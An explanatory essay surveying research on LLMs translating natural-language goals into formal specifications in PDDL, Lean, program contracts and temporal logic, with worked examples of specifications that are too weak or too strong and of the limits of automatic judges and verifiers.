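# Can Language Models Translate Natural-Language Goals into Correct Formal Specifications?

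## What a formal specification is and how a translation can be wrong

A formal specification states what is wanted in a language with exact rules, so that a machine can check whether something, such as a robot's plan, a proof of a theorem or a piece of software, meets it. For decades specialists wrote specifications by hand, and the cost kept the practice mostly inside safety-critical systems, as Ye, Yan and colleagues point out in *VERINA* (2025). Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, have made specifications cheap to write. LLMs now draft them from ordinary language for planners, robots, proofs, code, company policies and AI safety.

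Autoformalization is the automatic translation of natural language into a formal language. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues trace the term to 2018 work on mathematics. They propose also using it for planning, logic and knowledge bases, where researchers have been doing much the same thing under other names.

### What a verifier and a solver guarantee

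A verifier is a program that checks whether a plan, proof or piece of code meets a formal specification. A solver takes only formulas and decides whether they can all be true together, or whether one follows from the others.

Mensfelt and colleagues illustrate the solver's job by asking whether all squares are shapes, given that all squares have four sides and all four-sided things are shapes. A translator turns the premises into ∀x(Square(x) → FourSided(x)) and ∀x(FourSided(x) → Shape(x)), where ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". To test the conclusion, a solver can add its denial, that some square is not a shape, and look for a contradiction. It finds one, so the conclusion follows. If the translator had reversed the second premise, writing that every shape has four sides, the solver would report that the conclusion does not follow. That result is correct for those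 formulas but is the wrong answer to the original question. The solver cannot detect the error because it receives only the formulas.

The same limit applies to the most thoroughly verified software. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification prescribes. They report no functional defect in the verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. They still test that code, partly to confirm that the kernel does what they intended "as opposed to what the specification says". According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, so it does not cover a faulty chip.

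### Four formal languages

Most of the translation work in planning, robotics, mathematics and software uses one of four kinds of formal language.

| Language | One line of it | In words |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL | `:precondition (at ?airplane ?loc-from)` | An airplane can leave only from the airport where it is |
| Lean | `theorem odds : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m > n, Odd m` | Beyond every natural number there is a larger odd one |
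| Program contract | `res.size = s.size - 1` | The output is one element shorter than the input |
| Temporal logic | `G ¬stairs ∧ F kitchen` | Always stay off the stairs, and eventually reach the kitchen |

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, splits a task into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, each with its preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (what changes after it). The problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

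Lean is a language for stating and proving theorems. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every proof. Lean users say that a text compiles when Lean accepts it. A program contract has a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the inputs. Temporal logic expresses claims about order in time, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

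### Well-formed, faithful, and whether there was one meaning

Judging a translation involves three questions. The first is whether the output is well-formed, meaning that the formal language's checker accepts its grammar and types. The second is whether the output is faithful, meaning that it expresses what the text's author meant. The third is whether the author had one definite meaning.

A program can check whether the output is well-formed, but this check provides very little evidence that the output is faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a hypothetical translator that should formalize "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". In the Lean line above, `Nat.Prime m` would replace `Odd m`. Both statements are true and provable, and Lean accepts either, so the mistake can't be detected from the formal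 text alone.

The error in their other example is harder to spot. A textbook defines n as the least natural number with a certain property, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If no number has the property, then n and r do not exist, and the remark does not refer to anything. But Lean's function for "the least element of this set" returns 0 when the set is empty, so r becomes 1 and the remark can still be proved.

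A theorem's name also does not guarantee that its formal statement is correct. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something that is not the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean reference manual likewise distinguishes whether a proof is valid from what the theorem means. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends its strictest check for them, in which several independently written kernels compare what was proved with a trusted statement of the theorem. Even then, the manual lists human error in the trusted statement as a remaining risk.

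If a statement's author had no single definite meaning in mind, even a careful translation cannot recover one. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, therefore allow a third verdict besides faithful and unfaithful. They call a translation undecidable when the available text permits several reasonable readings and the translation is faithful to some but not others.

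### "Remove duplicates"

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows that even a simple request, to remove duplicates from a list of integers, can be read in two ways. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. The other removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a typical LLM writes code for the first reading. A user who meant the second gets a program that runs and looks right but doesn't do what they wanted.

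Two assertions, lines of code that raise an error when their condition is false, pin down the reading in which the 2 disappears:

```
assert all(numbers.count(num) == 1 for num in result)
assert all(num in result for num in numbers if numbers.count(num) == 1)
```

The upper line requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. The lower line requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the output. The output [1,2,3,4] fails because the input contains 2 twice, and [1,3,4] passes.

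Without the lower line, the specification is too weak because it allows output the author would reject. An empty list would pass, since it contains nothing that could break the remaining rule. A verifier would certify a program that returns an empty list for every input.

For a specification that is too strong, one that rejects something the author would accept, restore both lines and add this:

```
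assert len(result) < len(numbers)
```

A translator might well add the extra line on the reasoning that removing elements makes a list shorter. The line does no harm on Lahiri's example list, [1,2,3,2,4], so testing only that list would not reveal the error. But [1,3,4] has no repeats, so the correct output is [1,3,4] again, and the extra line rules it out because the length has not changed. No output satisfies all three lines for that input, so every correct program fails verification.

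A specification that is too strong usually gets noticed, because a good program fails verification or a planner finds no plan, unless the same LLM also writes the program and changes it to fit. A specification that is too weak tends to go unnoticed because verification succeeds.

Lahiri's pair is still slightly too weak. It accepts [1,1,3,4], which hardly anyone who asked for duplicates to be removed would want. It also accepts [4,3,1], and whether that is wrong depends on the user. Order matters to someone trimming a queue of customers, but someone who only wants to know which numbers occur once may be happy with any order. A tighter assertion, `result == [num for num in numbers if numbers.count(num) == 1]`, is exactly right for the first user and too strong for the second.

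Narrowing a contract's precondition weakens the specification as a whole, which is easy to miss. Ye and colleagues describe a function that removes the element at position k from an array s, counting from zero, with the precondition `k < s.size`. If a translator writes `k < s.size - 1`, the contract is too weak, because it no longer covers the last position and a program that fails there still satisfies it. Writing `k < s.size + 1` makes the contract too strong, because the program must also handle a position past the end, where there is nothing to remove.

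The usual technical terms for describing these faults, "sound" and "complete", are best avoided because papers define "sound" differently. Lahiri calls a specification sound when it rejects no correct program, while Ye and colleagues call it sound when it admits no incorrect one.

These errors predate LLMs. Meyer (1985) listed seven "sins" of people who write specifications, including silence, overspecification and ambiguity. Silence means that the text omits a feature of the problem, which typically leaves the specification too weak. Overspecification means that the text describes a feature of one possible solution instead of the problem, which tends to make the specification too strong.

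### Complete texts and incomplete requests

Translating a theorem from a textbook poses different problems from translating a one-line request to a coding assistant. The person who wrote the theorem has already said everything they mean, and if the sentence alone is unclear, the missing information is usually written down somewhere else.

Feng and colleagues describe a linear algebra textbook exercise about a vector space V. The exercise does not specify which numbers are the scalars for V, but an earlier passage in the book defines them as either the real or the complex numbers. A published formal version covered only complex scalars. Expert annotators later judged this version unfaithful and corrected it, which was possible because the book specified the scalars.

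Sometimes the meaning of a sentence depends on an unwritten convention. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded.) A word-for-word translation is false because the empty set is compact but has no point at which a maximum could occur. The faithful version adds the condition that the set is not empty, so the translator has to depart from the words to keep the meaning. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed statements.

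A request such as "remove duplicates" comes with no earlier text to explain it, so the translator must fill in what the author left unsaid by making decisions on the author's behalf. Lahiri considers this different enough from translating complete texts to call it "intent formalization" and to reserve "autoformalization" for complete texts. Mensfelt and colleagues use "autoformalization" more broadly, which is more convenient for comparing fields, but the distinction matters when assigning blame for errors. A wrong translation of a theorem departs from a meaning that a careful reader could have found, whereas a request may have no settled meaning on some points because the person never considered, for example, whether order mattered.

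Brooks argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that "the client does not know what he wants" (quoted in INNOQ's *the mythical man month*, 2004). He thought a client could not specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. If he was right, a good translator of requests needs to ask questions, or at least show the person two different outputs and let them choose.

### Why no program can certify faithfulness

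To certify that a formula faithfully translates an English sentence, a program would have to compare the formula with what the writer meant, which, in Lahiri's words, "exists only in the user's head". Adding a longer explanation or a worked example does not solve this problem, because it too may misstate the writer's meaning. Mensfelt and colleagues therefore distinguish the equivalence of meaning that a translation aims for from the computable check used in its place. They write that fully automatic verification of the equivalence itself "appears impossible even in principle".

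So every check in use compares the formula with a substitute for what the user meant, and each substitute can be wrong. For tests, someone has to label the correct outputs, and a labeller who thinks "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy will approve the wrong formula if the user wanted every copy removed. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) takes its expected outputs from a reference program, which an LLM may have written. It doesn't derive the specification from that program, because the specification would then copy the program's bugs, but those bugs can still make the expected outputs wrong.

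A reference answer, a formal version that an expert wrote earlier, allows a more exact comparison. But references can also be unfaithful, as the linear algebra exercise shows. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that one statement can have several faithful encodings, so a translation may differ from the reference and still be faithful.

Another option, proposed in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), is to translate the same task into two differently structured formal languages and check that the results agree. This should catch errors that occur in only one translation, but it will not catch a misreading that both share. For example, if both translations keep one copy of the 2, they will agree.

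The remaining check is a person's judgement, which the Lean community requires for any theorem whose statement its library does not already contain. People also miss errors. Lahiri cites a specification, which expert reviewers had labelled strong, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the output to occur in both inputs, with no repeats, so an empty list satisfied it even when the inputs had elements in common. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) fairly describes all such checks as "instruments rather than ground truth".

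Bastounis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. In their textbook example, a faithful translator must first know whether the number n exists, and should refuse to translate if it does not. They make n depend on whether certain polynomial equations have solutions in natural numbers. No program can answer that for every such equation, even one with access to a solution of the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). The theorem is correct, but its practical reach is limited because it concerns a family of texts built to be hard and doesn't show how often a translator will misread an ordinary sentence. The argument from the author's head is less impressive mathematically but covers far more cases, including two-word requests.

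The value of a passed check therefore depends on where the substitute came from. Tests that the author labels by hand carry some information about what the author meant, but tests from the same LLM that wrote the formula may contain the same misreading as the formula.

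## Planning tasks and robot instructions

Programs that find plans have existed for decades, but they accept only problems written in formal languages such as PDDL, which few people can write. An LLM that translates ordinary requests into PDDL would let people who can't write it use these programs.

### Writing the problem file

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between a person, an LLM and a planner. The person writes the domain file and supplies one worked example, a simple task in English with its problem file. Given the example and a new task, GPT-4 writes the new problem file. A classical planner then uses the two files to search for a plan, which GPT-4 translates into English.

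One task starts with a tower of five blocks. From the top down they are b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1, and b1 stands on the table. The robot must finish with b3 on b5, and with b4 on b1 and b1 on b2. When GPT-4 planned this directly, its fourth move put b2 on b5, where b3 was already sitting. When GPT-4 wrote a problem file instead, without seeing an example, it made two mistakes in the starting state:

```
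GPT-4 wrote:   (clear b5) (empty)
Correct:       (clear b5) (arm-empty) (on-table b1)
```

GPT-4 had made up the predicate `empty` (a predicate is a property or relation that can be true or false). The predicate in the domain file is `arm-empty`, and a program that compares the two files can catch the mismatch. The missing fact about b1 is harder to catch because the file is well-formed without it. Without that fact, b1 is not on the table, so the robot can never pick it up from there. When given an example to imitate, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner solved in twelve actions.

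Liu and colleagues ran 20 tasks in each of seven domains. GPT-4 saw an example in both columns below, which count any correct plan.

| Domain | GPT-4 plans directly | GPT-4 translates, a planner plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 30% | 90% |
| Tyreworld (replacing flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |
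| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Floortile (painting patterns on a floor) | 0% | 0% |

For Grippers, Barman and Tyreworld, the right-hand figures come from a fast planner that does not guarantee the shortest plan. A planner with that guarantee repeatedly ran out of time and scored 95%, 20% and 10%, respectively. Without the example, translation scored 0% in every domain.

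Most of the failures came from problem files that misdescribed the task. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, which made the task unsolvable.

### Writing the domain file too

In LLM+P, a person still had to write the rules of the world. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write those too. GPT-4 received a short English description of each action and wrote its preconditions and effects, one action at a time, adding each new predicate to a list that later actions could reuse. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because a predicate created for one action, such as whether a cupboard is open, may also be a precondition of another.

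GPT-4 wrote 41 actions this way, for a household robot, a delivery problem and Tyreworld. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors, 53 of them in the household domain. Only 3 of the 59 were syntax errors, and the rest were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, made more than 350 errors on the same actions.

One factual error concerned picking up an object from a piece of furniture. GPT-4 did not require that nothing be stacked on top of the object, although it had the predicates to express this. A syntax checker can't catch the omission because it only tests whether each predicate exists and has the right kinds of arguments. Detecting it takes knowledge of the physical world, since many actions, such as switching on a lamp, need no condition about stacking. With the resulting domain file, a planner could produce a plan in which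 the robot pulls a plate from the bottom of a pile, and a verifier using the same file would accept that plan.

Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 translate its PDDL into English so that a reviewer could read it and give feedback in English. One feedback message pointed out that the robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it. GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 messages. One of the three extra messages repeated a complaint, and the other two dealt with new errors that GPT-4 had introduced while making repairs. The students who annotated the errors were PDDL experts, so it is unclear how many of the errors an ordinary user would have noticed.

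With the corrected domain files, a classical planner found valid plans for 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 delivery tasks. GPT-4 planning alone found valid plans for 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. The classical planner's few failures all came from mistakes in translating the user's goal.

Some valid plans were odd. The planner sometimes had the robot put a knife on a toaster, since nothing in the files discouraged it. When GPT-4 planned directly, it rarely made such choices, and it also followed instructions about order that the available predicates could not express. Translation into PDDL had lost information that GPT-4 could use in its own plans.

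### Who checks the domain file?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made a general argument for this division of labour in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They began by claiming that LLMs cannot plan by themselves. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus scored 59% on Blocksworld, but 0% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, so they concluded that LLMs mostly retrieve plans that look similar to the task.

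They also argued that LLMs cannot check their own work. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. It did worse when it criticized its own answers, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

Their remedy is a loop in which the LLM proposes a plan and critics (programs or people outside the LLM) test it and report errors until a plan passes. An unreliable LLM can fail to produce a passing plan, but if the critics are sound, any plan that passes is correct.

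This argument works for plans, but a critic that tests a plan needs a domain file to test it against. If that file lacks the condition about stacked objects, the critic will always pass the bad plan. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that LLM-written domain files need checking and assign the job to people, with help from specialized critics. This lets people check the rules once instead of checking every plan, but the guarantee then depends on how good that review was. Guan's reviewers had 59 errors to find in 41 actions.

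Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tried to automate the review with a long series of checks on problem files, assuming the domain files were correct. Their system accepted a file only if it was well-formed, fitted the domain file and had a plan that a validator approved. A separate LLM call also had to judge the file faithful to the English description. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the files and judged them.

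On one benchmark, the system accepted 50% of the files when it had no example to work from, but only 27% were equivalent to the reference answer. The gap was far wider for tasks with durations and quantities, where the system, given an example, accepted 73% of the files but only 7% matched the reference. A file fails this comparison if it differs from the reference in anything beyond the names of objects, so some of the mismatches may still be faithful translations. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also had high acceptance and less reliable matching.

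Rosa and colleagues also compared 24 outputs with the English descriptions by hand, which avoids the problem with references. The LLM judge's verdicts matched theirs on 13, about what a coin toss would achieve. It accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The sample was small and the model was cheap. A poor judge can do harm when its feedback guides repairs. In one set of tasks, repair lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 67% to 57%.

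Evidence from outside the LLM is a better basis for checking. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tests an LLM-written domain file with example problems, known plans and landmarks, which are facts that every solution must make true at some point. A known plan can expose a file that is too strong, because the file will forbid one of the plan's steps, but it can't expose a missing precondition, because dropping a condition never blocks a plan that worked before. A landmark can expose a missing precondition. For example, if the bottom plate can't be reached without first clearing the plates above it, a file that lets a plan skip the clearing is too weak. But someone who knows the domain has to supply the landmarks or a correct model from which to compute them.

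### Newer results on whole tasks and on goals

The scores from 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write both PDDL files with no human corrections. It received English descriptions and a list of action names and parameters, and had to work out the predicates, preconditions and effects itself. It could edit its files, run a syntax checker and a planner, and use another LLM call to check whether the plan made sense. That call's input included the plan and the English text but not the PDDL, so errors in the files could not directly affect its result.

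Laule and colleagues tested the system on 106 problems from four held-out domains. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, it produced an applicable plan for 89.6% of them, meaning a plan that runs in a separate simulator with every action's preconditions met and the goal true at the end. This is a much better test than whether the planner found a plan, because the simulator does not use the LLM's files. The planner found plans for 104 of the problems, but 9 of those plans failed in the simulator.

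An applicable plan doesn't show that the domain file is faithful, and Laule and colleagues don't claim it does. A file that lacks an important precondition can still yield a good plan for a problem where the condition happens to hold, but it may yield a bad plan for one where it doesn't.

The mistake from 2023 turned up again in one of the four domains, which involves moving rings between pegs. LLMs often wrote rules that let the robot take a ring from underneath another. Without the plan reviewer, the success rate in that domain fell from 93% to 40%, so an LLM reviewer was useful here, unlike the one in Rosa's audit. The two experiments used different LLMs, and it may also be easier to spot an impossible step in a plan than a missing line in a file.

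Results depended heavily on the LLM. Five other open-weight models, run on the same system, scored between 0% and 61%, though each configuration ran only once. The results also weaken the claim that LLMs cannot plan. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% of the problems when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plan directly, which beat two older translation systems running on the same LLM. However, its direct plans failed on problems with more than 100 objects.

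Translating only the goal is a smaller job, and LLMs do it well. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planning to test video games. More than half of the goals came from people with no PDDL experience. Six models from 2025 (o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) correctly translated 92% to 96% of the goals.

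For half of the goals, the correct answer was to decline, because the human-written domain file could not express them. One domain could represent "Eliminate bot b1" but not eliminating a bot with a shotgun. A translator that left out the shotgun without warning the game tester would produce a well-formed goal that was too weak, and the tester would believe that the test had covered the weapon. The six models still wrote a goal for 2 to 4 of the 45 inexpressible requests. An early version of the prompt produced many more such errors, until Balyo and colleagues added reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

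### Linking a formula to the robot's world

A basic PDDL goal describes the desired final state. Temporal logic is a better fit for an instruction such as "stay off the stairs until someone opens the gate". The translator has to get the logical form right, here an "until" between two conditions, and separately link each condition to something the robot can recognize.

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, measured the two jobs separately. In one of their warehouse instructions, the robot must always be delivering a "long chair", waiting, or looking for a "glass for alcoholic beverage". With placeholders for the three activities, the logical form is just "always (1 or 2 or 3)". The linked version is:

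```
globally(deliver(bench, loading_dock) or idle or search(wine_glass))
```

A small model trained for the purpose got the logical form right in 100% of cases in all three test environments. Linking the terms was much harder. In the warehouse, the best LLM linked every term correctly in only 13% of the instructions. On the whole task, the best combination of tools reached 46% in the warehouse, 54% in a search-and-rescue setting and 60% in traffic control. One wrong link should make a formula wrong, so the 13% and 46% are hard to reconcile, and it is uncertain how much harder linking is. The LLMs were also small and are now old (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini).

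The perfect score for logical form is partly due to an easy test, because English and colleagues built all their instructions from 43 templates. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 different formulas, some of them deeply nested, and turned them into English. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula 68% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 63% of the time. Success fell as the formulas grew larger and their temporal operators were nested more deeply. The length of the English sentence made little difference once the researchers accounted for the formula's complexity.

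Randomly generated formulas are stranger than most things people ask of robots, so these rates probably understate performance on everyday instructions. The English inputs were also imperfect LLM paraphrases. Human reviewers rewrote 29% of them, which raised the average score by about 9 points. Stronger LLMs have appeared since these tests.

When Bayat and colleagues tied the placeholders to coloured regions on a robot's map, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate dropped to 48%. The later stages of their system were far more reliable. Software built a working controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements it supported, and every such controller satisfied its formula.

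### Implications in the wrong direction

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times. First-attempt success rates ranged from 63% to 83%. In 32 of the recorded errors, the model left out part of the requirement, while only 2 were syntax errors.

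The hardest requirement looked simple. It allowed a manual override except under two conditions, EMCON and HERO, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. GPT-5 mini wrote:

```
G((a & !e & !h) -> Xp)
```

`a` means that automatic mode is on, `e` and `h` stand for the two conditions, and `p` means that the override is permitted. `G` is "always", `X` is "at the next step" and `!` is "not". The formula means that whenever automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, the system permits the override at the next step.

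When EMCON is active, the part before the arrow is false, so the whole "if … then" formula is true whatever follows. GPT-5 mini's formula is too weak because the system can satisfy it while permitting the override during EMCON, which the requirement forbids. To express the prohibition, the arrow must point the other way, as in `G(p -> (!e & !h))`, which means that if the override is permitted, neither condition holds.

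Automatic checks on the formula alone miss most errors of this kind. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator and tested its output for correct syntax, contradictions and formulas that are always true. About 86% of the outputs passed all three tests, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. Among the wrong translations, 72% passed all three tests, and their most common error was incorrect grouping, such as writing "(p until q) implies r" for "p until (q implies r)". The general-purpose LLMs in the comparison, all from 2024, produced equivalent formulas at most 15% of the time. The checks were more useful during training, where rewarding the translator for passing them raised the share of equivalent formulas from 18% to 28%.

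Bayat and colleagues have a user check the formula before their software builds a controller. Fixed rules, with no LLM involved, translate the formula back into English, and the user confirms or rejects the result. For GPT-5 mini's formula, the user would read roughly that the system permits the override when neither condition holds, which sounds a lot like the original requirement. Bayat and colleagues leave for future work how much this check improves the final controllers.

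## Mathematical statements and software

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2022) reported that an LLM translated about a quarter of the mathematical competition problems it was given perfectly into the proof language Isabelle. Today's best models do much better on university mathematics, but their error rate has become harder to measure.

### Textbook statements in Lean

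*Beyond Compilation* uses 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The books contain no Lean versions to compare with, so a translation passed if it compiled and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

The main translator was an agent built on GPT-5.2. It could look things up in Mathlib (Lean's library of formal mathematics), get a draft from a smaller specialized model, and run Lean to read the error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%.

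Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that had compiled but that the judges had rejected, and the majority found 54 of them unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert who examined 70 of the accepted translations found 67 faithful. Correcting for both kinds of mistake would put the agent's true rate at roughly 61%, so the judges rejected slightly too many translations overall. On a random sample of translations by another system, Aristotle, the judges' verdict matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases.

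Much of the gap between translations that compile and translations that are faithful appeared when GPT-5.2 could read Lean's error messages. With no tools, 54 of its translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of those. With the error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. An agent can often remove an error by changing what the statement means. When agents with access to the messages finished in one or two steps, the judges accepted 82.9% of the results, compared with 11.5% when they took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements also take more steps, so the repairs do not explain the whole difference.

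One of the agent's errors concerned a set G of real n × n matrices. According to the textbook, if G is nonempty and closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The usual proof takes any matrix A in G and multiplies it by its inverse, on the unstated assumption that every matrix in G has one. The agent translated the two closure conditions as:

```
A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G
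A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G
```

Mathlib defines A⁻¹ for every square matrix A, and sets it to the zero matrix when A has no inverse. If G contains only the zero matrix, it satisfies both conditions, because zero times zero is zero and Mathlib's inverse of zero is also zero. But G does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. A faithful translation would add the condition that every matrix in G is invertible.

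GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 10. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so one of them missed the problem as well.

### When the translator is better than the judge

In October 2026, the same researchers tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% for each model. It had accepted 21% of its own translations made under the same conditions.

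That left 54 rejected translations that compiled. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each one with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked their conclusions. They classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors. They attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge and 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and could not separate those two causes in the remaining 7. Some of these findings don't rely on an LLM's judgment, because Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

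Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work, so the review was not fully independent. The same procedure missed about one in six errors in translations that people had already labelled. More importantly, nobody audited the translations GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' overall error rate is unknown. These models may also have seen the four textbooks in training, because all are public.

A formula in *Beyond Compilation* explains how most rejections can be real errors for one translator and false alarms for another, with the same judge. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

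```
e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 270 of its 340 rejections (79%) are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so 9 of its 108 rejections (8%) are correct.

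By the same arithmetic, only 1 of the 892 accepted translations in the second case would be unfaithful, if the judge still catches 90% of the errors. Many of the older systems' errors were crude, such as statements that were true by definition or had a placeholder instead of content. A strong translator's remaining errors may be subtler, which would make m higher.

Even the newest models have trouble finding such errors. Feng and colleagues gave eight models the textbook context for 460 translations and asked them to mark which phrases the Lean version had got wrong. The best, GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. This is stricter than asking for a yes-or-no verdict, because the model has to locate each error. In a related test that withheld the context, the best model recognized only 28.2% of the cases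 in which the remaining text was not enough to settle the question.

### Misstated open problems

Mathematicians have run into the same errors. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, translated into Lean for a project on prime numbers. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, proved it very quickly. It then emerged that Lean had treated several divisions as whole-number division, which discards the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n^1. The statement had compiled despite this error, and Tao took responsibility for not reviewing it carefully enough.

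Google DeepMind also maintains a large collection of open problems stated in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove them, and that people who inspect its results mostly find misstated problems. A prover is therefore useful for checking translations, since an unexpectedly easy proof of a famous problem suggests that the statement is wrong. It is much less useful when the wrong statement is as hard as the right one.

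People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics also review every contribution to the project, and new definitions should come with small proven facts that test whether they behave as expected. Errors still get through. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) describes one in a Paul Erdős problem about extending certain sets of integers to sets with a special property "modulo v". The Lean version accidentally allowed v to be 0. ChatGPT wrote the paper's entire Lean proof, which is thousands of lines long, but the mathematicians checked the statement themselves.

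The risk of misstatement is probably lower in some areas than in others. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures about integer sequences that a Gemini-based agent translated into Lean. It argues that the risk is relatively low for such conjectures because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations, rather than objects that depend on long chains of library definitions. This is plausible, but Tao's error was in elementary arithmetic.

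### Testing a contract before writing the program

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, describes a way to test a software specification before anyone has written the program, using some inputs and their correct outputs. A specification that rejects a correct output is too strong. The tester then makes the outputs wrong and counts how many the specification rejects. If it accepts many of them, it is too weak.

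Lahiri applies this to the "common elements" contract, which expert reviewers had rated strong although an empty list satisfies it. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the line at fault is:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The repair is to replace `==>` ("implies") with `<==>` ("if and only if"), so that anything in both lists must also be in the result. For the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the two versions treat possible outputs as follows:

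| Output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3], the correct answer | accepts | accepts |
| [2,5] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |

If the tester had tried only [2,5], the weak contract would have looked fine. The altered outputs therefore need to resemble mistakes that people and LLMs make, and Lahiri considers this one of the hard parts. Across the full set of specifications, this kind of testing found three that experts had mislabelled and two that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent.

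An imperfect specification can still be useful. Lahiri reports an experiment on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, in which LLM-written postconditions caught one bug in eight. Some of these bugs had escaped Daikon, an established tool that infers such conditions from a program's behaviour.

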